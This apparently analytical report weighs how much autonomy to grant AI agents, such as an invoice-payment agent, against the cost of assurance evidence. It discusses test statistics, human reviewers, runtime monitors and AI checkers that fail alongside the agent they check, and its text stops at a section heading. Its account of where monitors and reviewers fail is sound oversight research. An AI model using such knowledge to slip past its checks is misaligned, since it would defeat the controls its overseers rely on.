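# Choosing how much autonomy to grant an AI system by what it costs to assure

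## Autonomy, assurance and the question to be tested

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in some environment instead of only answering questions. For example, a firm can let an agent check its suppliers' invoices and pay them alone. It can let the agent prepare each payment but release the money only after a person approves. Or it can have the agent draft payments and leave the rest to a clerk. The software may be the same in all three arrangements, but they differ in how much it may do before a person has to act, and in how the firm becomes confident that the right supplier gets the right amount. If the agent pays alone, the firm needs good evidence about it before the first payment goes out. If a person approves each payment, part of the firm's confidence comes from that person's checks, and the firm pays for the time they spend on every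 invoice.

Safety engineers have long argued that designers should consider the cost of assurance evidence when deciding what a system will do, and should build something less ambitious if the evidence would otherwise be unaffordable. Whether this argument applies to AI agents is a separate question from whether the people who build and deploy agents actually reason this way, and loose vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "agent". OpenAI's definition includes independence, and Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Definitions like these assume considerable autonomy before anyone has chosen it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, require only that an agent operate and act in an environment, which leaves the amount of autonomy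 open.

### Five roles for the user

A system's *autonomy level* is how much it may do before a person must decide, approve or step in. Engineers have graded automation in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely to the levels of driving automation. The 2021 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* defines the driving levels by the roles that the user and the system play. Feng and colleagues similarly grade an AI agent by what is left for its user to do. The user may be another AI system, but for the invoice agent it is a clerk. Their five levels, applied to the invoice agent, are as follows.

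| Level and user's role | Division of work | Control the user must have | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves | Drafts a payment when the clerk asks for one |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can edit the agent's work | Handover in both directions and a shared view of progress | Takes the routine invoices while the clerk takes the disputed ones |
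| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Works through the month's invoices and asks which suppliers matter most |
| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the user only at obstacles and consequential actions | Approval requests, on conditions the user can set | Prepares every payment and stops for a signature |
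| 5. Observer | The agent does everything; the user reads the logs | An emergency off switch | Pays; the clerk can only watch or shut it down |

An agent's level depends partly on which steps need approval. An agent that needs consent before every step has little autonomy on this scale, however able it is, while one that needs consent only for the payment is at level 4. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents publicly available at the end of 2025 and found that most operate across a range of levels. Within one product, ordinary chat can be level 1 and a "deep research" function anywhere from level 3 to level 5. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval at a checkout, whereas Perplexity's Comet, an agent built into a web browser, goes ahead once the user has started it. The thing to compare is therefore the autonomy that a deployer allows for a particular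 kind of action.

### Capability, reach and operating domain

Capability is what a system can do, and a deployer can change a system's autonomy without changing its capability. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels of autonomy with the same model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States), changing only the user's role. They also note that a weak agent can run unattended when its task is simple and well defined. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) turns the distinction into a procedure for organisations, with one scale for what an agent can do and another for what it may do. The capability rating informs the permission but does not determine it.

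The distinction is harder to maintain when measuring autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level by running it on test tasks without help, then increasing user involvement until it reaches a set success rate. This measures the least help the agent needs, which seems closer to capability than to permission. By contrast, according to SAE International's driving standard, *J3016* (2018), the manufacturer assigns the level as a statement of design intent, and no set of tests could conclusively verify it. Design intent is the more useful notion for a study of how people choose autonomy.

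An agent's reach is what it can perceive and affect through its tools and data. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a separate axis from autonomy. An agent that makes payments on its own from an account holding a few hundred pounds has the same autonomy as one that does so from the firm's main account, but it can do far less damage.

The *operating domain* is the set of conditions and tasks within which a system is allowed to act. The firm might confine its agent to known suppliers, to amounts below a ceiling, and to invoices that match an order. SAE International calls a system's role "orthogonal" to the conditions in which it performs that role, and says that an accurate description of any driving feature below the top level has to give both. A passenger lift, for example, is fully automatic and nobody approves its journeys, but its domain is a shaft, some doors and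 a short list of floors, so an engineer can examine nearly everything that might happen there. In the standard's own example, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run for decades at level 4, where the vehicle needs no human fallback. A level 3 car keeps a human in reserve, but is technically harder to build if it has to cope with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather.

More autonomy therefore need not cost more to assure, although much writing on agents assumes that it does. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) adopts the axiom that each higher level requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark, and describes this as a design requirement, not a theorem. The axiom is reasonable within a fixed domain, since removing the approver removes a check that something else must replace. Carmakers encountered this effect when a consortium of six of them drew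 up test methods for vehicles on public roads. The methods covered level 2 features, which a driver supervises. For level 3 and above, according to Tellis, in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, the consortium judged the possible tests "virtually unlimited" and left them out of the project. The axiom fails across different domains, as the lift shows.

A lift is automated rather than autonomous under the definition used by Dstl, the research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence, which reserves "autonomous" for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated. That distinction is fair, and it helps explain why evidence becomes expensive when a system must handle a great variety of situations, including ones its designers did not foresee. A designer who wants cheaper evidence can keep a person in the loop or narrow the range of situations the system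 must handle.

Invoice work is varied. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) analyses a multinational company's purchasing records, which cover 251,734 cases from order to payment and about 1.6 million events. The process has 42 states if each is defined only by the last activity, and 668 if the definition also includes the type of item, the value at stake, the rule for verifying the invoice, and whether a person or a machine acted. With 668 states, 1.7% of decisions involved a combination of state and next step that appears fewer than 50 times in the log, and 12.5% involved one that appears fewer than 1,000 times. A firm could therefore have ample evidence about the common paths and still know little about the rare ones.

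### What assurance is and what it costs

*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. Dstl's short guide, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), gives the fullest plain account. Evidence about a complex system comes in many pieces, so someone has to arrange it into a *safety case* (some engineers say "dependability case"), a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Dstl wants the evidence to include honest attempts to make the system misbehave, and suspects that anyone who has found no negative evidence has not looked hard enough.

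Tests provide evidence for assurance but are not enough on their own. Each test checks one function against a pass mark, and a thousand passed tests establish little until someone argues that they resemble the conditions of use. Assurance is also not a guarantee, because a well-assured invoice agent can still pay the wrong supplier. Assurance differs from insurance too, which compensates the firm after a wrong payment but gives no reason to think that wrong payments are unlikely.

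Dstl says assurance costs more when more evidence is needed. The amount needed depends on how likely failure is, how bad it would be, how many systems will run, and for how long. A transatlantic airliner needs a great deal of evidence, while a few devices used briefly may need little. Dstl says that how much evidence is enough for a given risk is an unanswered question.

*Assurance cost* means everything spent to gain and keep this confidence. Much of it is spent before a system starts work. Developers have to collect data and check its labels, sometimes by paying several people to label the same items. For critical functions, Dstl recommends that an independent team test the system on independent data. If the tests run in a simulation, someone has to show that the simulation resembles the real setting. This spending can recur, because a change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware calls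 for new tests. Assurance cost also includes delay, since a system does no good while its evidence is being gathered.

Other costs recur with each action. A *review* is a check of an agent's action or output, by a person or a machine, before it takes effect. Its *catch rate* is the fraction of harmful actions it stops, and its *false-block rate* is the fraction of harmless ones it stops. A person who approves everything has a catch rate of zero but must still be paid. Pal and Bhattacharya give a formula for the recurring cost. If a decision the agent takes alone costs *a*, and one it passes to a person costs a larger amount *h*, then a case with *T* decisions, of which *E* go to a person, costs *aT* + (*h* − *a*)*E*. The second term is the added cost of human oversight, and it grows with each decision passed to a person. They then add a penalty for each error the agent makes unsupervised,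 so that the total also reflects the cost of removing oversight.

That penalty is a loss from failure and is best kept separate from assurance cost, which is what people spend to reduce such losses. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), on agents that write software, treats autonomy as something an organisation funds from three budgets: computing, risk and human attention. Most of the attention budget is assurance cost as this report uses the term, because it goes on review, approval and escalation (passing hard cases to a person). Assurance also uses part of the computing budget, for test runs. Expected losses from failure belong to the risk budget.

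*Assurability* is how cheaply people can produce and check convincing evidence about a system. *Design for assurability* means choosing a system's functions and structure so that the evidence for its safety is affordable. Restricting the invoice agent to known suppliers would be a small example. Another would be adding a *runtime monitor*, a separate and simpler component that checks actions as they happen and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. If a few lines of ordinary code block any payment to an unfamiliar bank account, the firm needs less evidence about how the AI model treats such accounts.

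### Three claims, and how to test one of them

These terms help separate three claims that are often made together. The prescriptive claim is that designers should consider assurance cost when choosing autonomy levels. The descriptive claim is that developers and deployers already do. The policy claim is that prices or rules should make them do so, for instance through certificates that cap an agent's autonomy level.

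*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports the prescriptive claim. It says the share of actions that should go unreviewed follows from the ratio of expected harm to review cost. Other statements could be read as either advice or descriptions of what happens. One is in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, which holds that autonomy levels "depend on the strength of the verification signal available", that is, on how reliably someone can tell whether the output is right. The difference matters for policy because a rule that obliges deployers to weigh assurance cost adds little if they already weigh it and bear the harm their systems do. The case for a rule is stronger where a deployer's *loss share*, the part of the harm from an error that falls on the deployer, is small. For example, a firm that overpays an invoice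 bears the loss, but if it leaks the supplier's bank details, the supplier bears most of the harm.

Observation can settle only the descriptive claim, which predicts that autonomy is lower where checking is more expensive, if stakes and capability are equal. Suppose a firm receives two invoices for the same sum, one for goods that its warehouse has logged and the other for a consultant's advice. Software can instantly match the first to a delivery record, but somebody has to ask whether the consultant did the work. If an AI agent errs equally rarely on both, and the firm lets it pay for the goods without approval but requires a signature for the advice, the cost of checking is a likely reason. Equal error rates are hard to find in practice because tasks that are hard to check are often hard to do. They are also hard to confirm, because nobody knows the error rate very well where checking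 is expensive.

Autonomy should also change when checking gets cheaper, but the direction depends on the kind of checking. A firm should let the agent do more by itself when advance evidence or automatic checks become cheaper. Cheaper human approval should, if anything, reduce autonomy, because a firm has less reason to do without an approver who is quick and inexpensive. Evidence that autonomy rose as oversight became cheaper is therefore of little use unless we know which kind of oversight became cheaper and whether a better model arrived at the same time.

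Finally, if the claim is right, decision-makers should give this reason, preferably in documents written when they made the choice. Stated reasons are weak evidence alone, since people give neater accounts of their motives afterwards. Silence is even weaker evidence, since Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of 25 of the 30 agents they studied disclosed no internal safety results. Widespread *unverified deployment*, which means letting a system act where nobody has checked it, would be the strongest evidence against the claim. Comet may be an example. It had the highest autonomy in the index, and Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation specific to it, though Perplexity may have done unpublished safety work.

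Even a strong correlation between expensive checking and low autonomy would not rule out other explanations. The simplest is that the firm keeps an approver because the agent makes too many mistakes. In that case, autonomy should rise with each better model, even if the cost of checking stays the same.

Liability is another explanation. Air Canada was held liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave wrong guidance on bereavement fares, a case that Pal and Bhattacharya cite. A firm with that case in mind may want a human signature mainly so that someone is answerable. It would keep its approver even if the approver never caught an error, whereas a firm that cared only about the value of the check would not. The two explanations overlap, because a deployer who bears more of the loss has more reason to pay for assurance.

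Regulation can produce the same arrangement. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* observes that low autonomy in high-stakes work is often a deliberate choice to meet accountability and audit requirements. Purchasing departments had approval rules and separation of duties before they had agents, so an approver may be left over from those rules. If rules are the cause, autonomy should change when the rules change, or differ between jurisdictions for the same product. But a rule may work by requiring more evidence, in which case it affects autonomy by raising the cost of assurance.

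Lastly, customers may not want the autonomy on offer. In *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, Henn (2015) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the automatic lift dates from around 1900. It took more than 50 years to become ubiquitous because the public was not comfortable riding without an operator. A recorded voice and a large red stop button helped people accept it.

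## Theory from safety engineering: why evidence is costly and how design can make it cheaper

Suppose a firm wants its invoice agent to pay suppliers without approval, and will tolerate at most one wrong payment in 10,000. The most direct evidence would be a trial in which somebody checks every payment and finds no errors. If the agent errs on each payment independently with probability *p*, its chance of making *n* correct payments in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p*, the firm needs an error-free run so long that an agent with an error rate of *p* or higher would have at most a 5% chance of completing it. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), which is about 3/*p* when *p* is small.

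### What a clean record can establish

For the invoice agent, the rule requires 30,000 checked payments. At five minutes a check, that is 2,500 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one clerk's working time. A single error would raise the requirement to about 47,000 payments. Higher confidence also requires more tests. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, Jackson (2009) estimates that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 5,000 tests, all of them passed. If testing turns up ten bugs, the developer needs about 20,000 further tests without a failure. Jackson points out that each bug found is evidence that there are more to find, although many programmers feel more confident after finding bugs.

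Fatal road accidents are much rarer than payment errors. The US rate is a little over ten per billion miles (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*). To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate is no higher, its developer would need a little under 300 million miles without a fatal accident. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 13 years to cover that distance.

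For civil airliners, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Under the 3/*p* rule, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby's figure is lower, at about 115,000 years, but gives only even odds. The requirement is less extravagant than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if one critical system on each of 1,000 aircraft met it, the fleet would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single unit on test would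 run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and with 10,000 units the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

AI agents can be tested faster than aircraft, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and replay a month's invoices in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli calculated how much time faster testing can save. A flight controller takes in about ten inputs a second and its tests can't be sped up, so it needs 1.14 million years of testing. If a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, meeting the same target would take 1.32 years. But they add that someone must also determine whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. This checking probably accounts for most of the cost of testing an AI agent, since running 30,000 invoices through a model is cheap compared with finding out whether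 it should have paid them.

Fast tests also prove less than their number suggests because, as Littlewood and Strigini stress, a program's reliability in one setting does not establish its reliability in another. A repair may introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in it except another long run without failure. A new version of the model behind an agent seems to raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

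A developer also cannot avoid this problem by finding faults, fixing them and extrapolating the improvement. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In a command and control system whose record Littlewood and Strigini give, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

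How, then, does anyone justify flying in an airliner? Engineers have other evidence besides tests, and Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, gives a formula for what it contributes. Let *c* be the probability that the software contains no faults at all, and *f* the chance that it fails on any one demand if it does contain some. The probability that it survives *n* demands is then

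*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first does not depend on *n*. An assessor who has studied the requirements, design and code closely enough to be 90% sure that there are no faults therefore has grounds for confidence that the system will run for a billion hours without failing. No feasible test could provide those grounds alone. This kind of study is expensive, and it depends on having such material to examine, which is a difficulty with AI models.

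### What a reviewer changes

Many firms would rather have a person approve each payment than test the agent on 30,000 payments without an error. If the agent takes harmful actions at a rate *e* and the reviewer catches a fraction *d* of them, harm gets through at the rate *e*(1 − *d*). This stays below a target *p* as long as *e* is below *p*/(1 − *d*). The reviewer thus raises the permitted error rate by a factor of 1/(1 − *d*), and the number of error-free trials required falls by the same factor. The table applies this to a target of one wrong payment in 10,000, with 95% confidence in each claim separately.

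| Catch rate | Error rate the agent may have | Clean payments needed from the agent | Harmful payments the reviewer must catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | None |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 5 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 29 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 300 | 299 |

The last column is included because the catch rate needs evidence too. To show that a reviewer misses fewer than one harmful payment in ten, the firm has to watch that reviewer catch 29 in a row. If the agent errs once in 1,000 payments, it takes about 29,000 payments to produce 29 errors, and somebody else must check all of those payments to find any errors the reviewer missed. Adding the reviewer therefore no longer reduces the testing needed. In general, the reviewer needs to face about 3/(1 − *d*) errors, and if they arrive at the rate *p*/(1 − *d*), the firm has to wait for about 3/*p*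 payments, however good the reviewer is.

A reviewer therefore reduces the total evidence needed only if the firm can plant errors instead of waiting for them. Planting errors takes little effort, but the resulting estimate is right only if the reviewer catches the agent's own errors as often as the planted ones. Suppose a clerk catches 90% of planted errors, most of which are wrong amounts. If the agent handles amounts well and is mainly fooled by convincing forgeries, and the clerk catches only half of those, five times as much harm gets through as the firm calculated. The simple formula holds for planted errors only if the reviewer's misses are independent of what makes the agent err. A better model might even widen the gap between the two catch rates by removing the easy errors and leaving the ones that people also find hard to spot.

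Human reviewers also become less independent of a machine as they are exposed to it, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and attack software. Their independence depends on both the person and the machine. People who read the machine's output begin to adopt its assumptions, and they relax when it is reliably right. The paper proposes remedies that include making reviewers form a judgement before they see the machine's answer and regularly planting errors to keep them alert. Both take reviewers' time, which adds to the cost of assurance.

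### The design argument of 2007

If evidence is this expensive, a developer can either pay for it or build a system that needs less of it. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) makes the fullest argument for the second option. A committee of the US National Academies wrote it after government agencies grew worried about the cost and effectiveness of existing ways of certifying software. The committee puts the burden of proof on the developer, treating software as "guilty until proven innocent". It says that nobody should call software dependable without a dependability case that outsiders can check, and that reviewing the case should cost at most a tenth of what it cost to construct.

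Testing alone cannot support such a case, partly because software is discontinuous. An engineer who loads a beam with one tonne and then with two learns something about every weight in between, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on another that differs by a single character. The developer must therefore also analyze how the software works, and the committee thinks that compelling analysis at reasonable cost is likely only for components that are small by modern standards.

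The committee argues that this evidence usually cannot be added once the system is built. A case has to show that the requirements describe what people need in the world, that the design meets the requirements, and that the code follows the design. Each step needs records that developers will not have kept unless they were planning a case. The committee says a case made afterwards might be possible in theory, but expects it to be too expensive in practice. Jackson calls it nearly impossible, partly because the reasons for design decisions are fresh only when people make them. If this is right, it is a problem for firms that deploy AI agents, because they usually buy the model ready-made. Their most complex component is then finished before the case begins, and they control only the design of the system around it.

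The ease of making the case should therefore influence the design from the start. The committee writes that such considerations "will permeate the development", affecting the choice of features, the architecture and the programming language. Jackson adds that the cost of making a system dependable should vary with the extent and complexity of its critical properties, not with the size of the whole system. Developers must therefore decide what is *not* critical, which Jackson finds they are often too timid to do. For example, a radiotherapy machine may sometimes be unavailable but must never give a patient an overdose, and a team that can state this difference has much less to prove than one that treats every function alike.

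Even so, the case will sometimes cost too much. The committee then advises limiting the system's functions and complexity, and adds that if no acceptable trade-off exists, it may not be possible to build the system with current technology. This advice bears most directly on autonomy, because acting without approval is one of an agent's functions. A firm that cannot afford the evidence for a system that makes payments on its own can build one that prepares payments for a person to sign. A developer may instead relax the requirement. Jackson describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration specified an air traffic control system with at most three seconds of downtime a year, although collecting the data to substantiate that figure would have taken ten years. The agency later changed the limit to five minutes, then cancelled the system after spending several billion dollars.

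Under the committee's last premise, a designer can't solve the problem simply by handing it to a person. If a system meets its safety criteria only when people behave in certain ways, those people are components of the system, and the evidence must include an estimate of how likely they are to behave as required. For an aircraft that relies on its pilots to respond correctly, the analysis has to cover their training and the probability of human error. A person who approves an agent's payments is a component in the same sense, so lowering the agent's autonomy replaces evidence about the agent with evidence about the approver.

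I find few weak joints in this argument once a reader accepts where it puts the burden of proof.

The National Research Council committee left it to developers and buyers to decide how much dependability is appropriate and worth paying for, so a developer who doesn't have to give anyone a dependability case has no need to design for one. The committee also noted that consumer software companies of the time disclaimed responsibility. Apple and Adobe, for instance, supplied software "as is" and "with all faults", and they bore a small share of the losses. The committee expected its approach to require radical changes at most software organisations, which suggests that in 2007 few of them let the cost of evidence shape their designs. It had little data on which development methods work, so its argument rests on reasoning and on the record of some critical projects.

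Johnson and Butler of NASA had already argued in *Design for Validation* that engineers should design systems they can rigorously validate, and that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities nobody can accurately determine. They were reacting to the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on digital flight controls. The British Civil Aviation Authority had certified it, although its head of avionics admitted that the authority could not establish what it wanted to know about the software "to a fully verifiable level".

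### Simplify, isolate, restrict

Simplifying a system reduces the number of situations that the evidence has to cover. The designer removes functions, then interactions between those that remain, until an analyst can follow what the system will do. The National Research Council committee expected simplicity to be by far the most cost-effective measure for high dependability, but warned that it is neither easy nor cheap. According to Littlewood and Strigini, designers often adopt software because it is more reliable than the hardware it replaces, but then use its flexibility to add features, which makes the product harder to validate. An invoice agent that can also renegotiate payment terms by email is probably a modern example.

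Isolation lets a designer keep a complicated system but analyse only a small part of it. The designer states the critical property, for example that money goes only to accounts the firm has verified, and gives one small component sole responsibility for it. The designer must then show that nothing else in the system can interfere with that component, so that the analyst can treat the rest as non-critical. In the invoice system, a short program could hold the bank credentials and the list of verified accounts, and the AI model could only send it requests. Jackson's example is an online shop that separates billing from product search, so that a fault in the search code cannot cause a wrong charge.

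Separation reduces the work of assurance only if it is real, and showing that it is real also takes evidence. If the model can edit the list of verified accounts, the short program gives no protection. Users' habits can also undermine isolation later. The committee gives the example of a moving map in a cockpit, which is not generally critical to flight but which a pilot may come to depend on. A summary that the invoice agent writes for the clerk could become critical in the same way if the clerk stops opening the invoices.

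Restricting the operating domain can reduce the stakes as well as the variety of situations. Suppose the firm cuts the ceiling on unapproved payments to a tenth. A wrong payment can then cost at most a tenth as much, so a firm that cares only about expected loss can tolerate ten times the error rate. By the 3/*p* rule, it needs 3,000 clean payments instead of 30,000.

However, a restriction also requires evidence of its own. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the safety case for an autonomous system into a claim that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and a claim that it remains safe outside it. For the first claim, the developer defines the context, shows that the definition is adequate, identifies hazardous scenarios and shows that the design deals with them. For the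 second, the developer must show that the system recognises the boundary of the context, crosses it safely and has a strategy for minimising risk once outside.

Domains with clear boundaries are therefore much cheaper to assure than those with vague ones. Ordinary code can check whether an invoice exceeds £500 or comes from a listed supplier. If the firm restricts the agent to "routine" invoices, something has to judge what is routine, and that judgement may be as hard to assure as the payment decision. A car that may drive itself only in good visibility raises the same problem, because it has to detect when visibility is poor.

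### A simple monitor around a complex controller

Aviation engineers have another method, which leaves the complicated component as it is and surrounds it with simple ones. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) calls this runtime assurance and explains how it works and whether it suits AI. The method has four steps.

1. The complex controller, which may be an AI model, produces an output.
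2. A runtime monitor with inputs it can trust checks for conditions that could violate safety, such as an invalid input or an output outside safe limits.
3. If the monitor finds nothing wrong, the output goes through.
4. If it does find something wrong, a switch transfers control to a simple backup, which keeps the system in a safe state.

This design makes assurance cheaper because only the simple parts need the strictest evidence. Civil aviation grades its assurance requirements from level A, the strictest, to level E. With conventional software, engineers could develop the monitor and backup to level A and the complex function to level C. Fenn and colleagues report compelling evidence that this arrangement works well in aviation.

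For the invoice agent, the monitor could be a program that checks each payment against the supplier list, the order and the delivery record. The backup would hold the payment and notify a clerk. This backup is easy to build because holding a payment usually causes nothing worse than a late fee. An aircraft's backup is harder to build because it has to keep the aircraft flying. Other things being equal, a monitor should be cheapest for agents whose actions can wait.

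A monitor of this kind also avoids part of the independence problem that affects human reviewers. Rushby reports a theory, developed with Littlewood, in which the combined system's reliability depends on the operational system's reliability and the probability that the monitor is free of faults. Suppose one in 1,000 payments the agent attempts is harmful, and analysis makes the firm 90% sure that the monitor is faultless. Multiplying one in 1,000 by the 10% chance of a fault gives at most one harmful payment in 10,000. The firm does not have to show that the two components fail on different payments, because a faultless monitor catches every harmful payment. The calculation works only for a monitor simple enough to analyse in this way, which rules out a clerk or a second AI model.

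"Faultless" here means meeting the safety requirement, and people can write the wrong requirement. Jackson describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. A software interlock, meant to prevent reverse thrust in the air, allowed it only when the wheels were turning. The aircraft slid on a film of water on the wet runway and its wheels did not turn, so the interlock blocked reverse thrust when the pilots needed it. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The software did what its designers had specified, but they had treated turning wheels as equivalent to being on the ground. Rushby therefore counts a monitor's false alarms as a danger as well as a nuisance.

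Fenn and colleagues identify three conditions that current aviation practice would impose if the monitor, switch and backup had to meet level A. The AI function must itself reach at least level C. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the AI function, in all operating conditions. And no failure of the AI function may cause the monitor to fail. They think developers could in principle meet the last condition by isolating the monitor, but find it unclear whether the other two can be met. Engineers usually assume that a monitor costs much less to build and assure than the function it monitors, but this may not hold for AI. Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are often learned models themselves. If the decision to switch requires judgement under uncertainty, assuring the monitor may be at least as hard as assuring the controller.

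### Systems without a readable design

Most of these methods assume that someone can read the design of at least the critical part. Conventional software has written requirements, a visible structure and records of how people developed it. Rushby observes that machine learning has none of these, only training data. An assessor therefore has no sound basis for assigning a value to *c*, the probability in the earlier formula that there are no faults. The evidence about the model is then mostly its test record, and the 3/*p* rule applies in full. Fenn and colleagues find no broadly accepted method for determining the failure rates of learned components, and conclude that using such a component without a monitor may be acceptable only where safety requirements are minimal.

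The usual answer is to assure the system without trying to prove things about the model. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that developers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and have something outside them check their outputs. Rushby is optimistic because checking is much easier than doing. A lane-keeping system has to find the lane, whereas its monitor only has to check that the way ahead is clear. Engineers could write the highway code or the rules of safe flight as formal requirements and have monitors enforce them. Rushby presents this as a plausible theory that still needs practical investigation. The Safety Critical Systems Club's guidance, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022), sets objectives for the learned computation, the architecture around it and the whole platform, but acknowledges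 that their justification is much stronger in theory than in practice.

How widely the answer applies depends on the task. Bloomfield and Rushby order systems by how much the AI does, from only interpreting sensor data to doing everything. General-purpose language models that act through a computer screen, for example to write software or deal with customers, are at the far end, and their correct behaviour is hard to specify and check. The invoice agent falls in between, because simple software can check a delivery but not a consultant's advice. The theory therefore supports high autonomy for an opaque model when people can write down what must never happen, but it is little help for other tasks.

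### When the checker and the agent fail together

When no simple program can check an AI system, a developer may use a second AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this will often be necessary, but want the checker to be diverse from the system it checks and demonstrably more reliable. Diversity is hard to establish. If an agent errs once in 1,000 actions, the checker misses one error in 100, and their failures are independent, one action in 100,000 will be harmful. But if a tenth of the agent's errors come from something that always makes the checker fail too, such as a misleading phrase in a document they both read, and the checker still misses one in 100 of the rest, the rate rises about elevenfold, to one in 9,000.

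To discover this by testing, the developer would have to run the agent and checker together, and confirming a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without a failure. Assuming independence was supposed to make those trials unnecessary. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with an older technique, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system compares their outputs. They concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the reliability levels that life-critical systems need, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby still saw no feasible way to validate independence.

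Separate sensors help, but Fenn and colleagues note that a monitor with its own sensors will probably detect less accurately than the main system, which has better equipment. A monitor that uses the main system's sensors is subject to their faults. A developer can make shared failures less likely by using different training data, different sources of information or a checker that applies explicit rules, but none of these measures provides a number to use in the calculation.

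### Safety benefits that caution gives up

The system that is easiest to assure may be less safe than the one it displaces. Jackson holds that functionality and dependability are inherently in conflict, and some functions save lives. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons fail quite often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, partly by allowing operations that no human surgeon could attempt. Designers of military aircraft face a similar choice between simple, conservative designs that protect the crew from faults and sophisticated ones that protect it from the enemy. Hawkins and colleagues allow for this trade-off in their guidance, which requires anyone defining "sufficiently safe" to weigh the new risks of autonomy against its potential safety benefits.

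The objection works against an absolute standard of proof. Suppose clerks misdirect one payment in 100 and the agent only one in 1,000. If the firm demands evidence that the agent errs less than once in 10,000 payments, it will almost certainly never get it, because that would take about 30,000 correct payments in a row, and an agent that errs once in 1,000 has practically no chance of making them. The firm will then keep its clerks, who make ten times as many errors. Showing that the agent is better than the clerks takes only about 300 correct payments in a row, and an agent this good would pass that trial about three times in four. The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on what the agent replaces. The firm still needs some evidence, because without a trial it does not know whether its agent errs once in 1,000 payments or once in 20.

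A developer can also gather part of the evidence in service, as Rushby describes for a new airliner. Only a few aircraft fly at first, so the manufacturer needs confidence for only the first six months, which flight tests can provide. The record of those months then supports predictions for a larger fleet over the next six, and the authorities can ground the fleet if trouble appears. If assessors are more than 90% sure that the software has no faults, a clean record can support useful predictions over a total period up to ten times as long. Without that prior confidence, a system that has run for some time without failure has only about an even chance of running for the same time again. A firm that knows only that its agent has made 1,000 correct payments lacks that confidence, so it has reason to extend the agent's freedom in smaller steps.

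## Engineering histories: when the cost of proof changed the design

In the late 1980s the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario was ready to start work, but its owner, the utility Ontario Hydro, had no licence to run it because of the software in its two shutdown systems. A shutdown system monitors conditions such as a reactor's temperature and power, and stops ("trips") the reactor if they become unsafe. According to *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011), Darlington's were the first in Canada to make that decision in software, and the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no experience of judging such a system.

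### Darlington: proof after the fact

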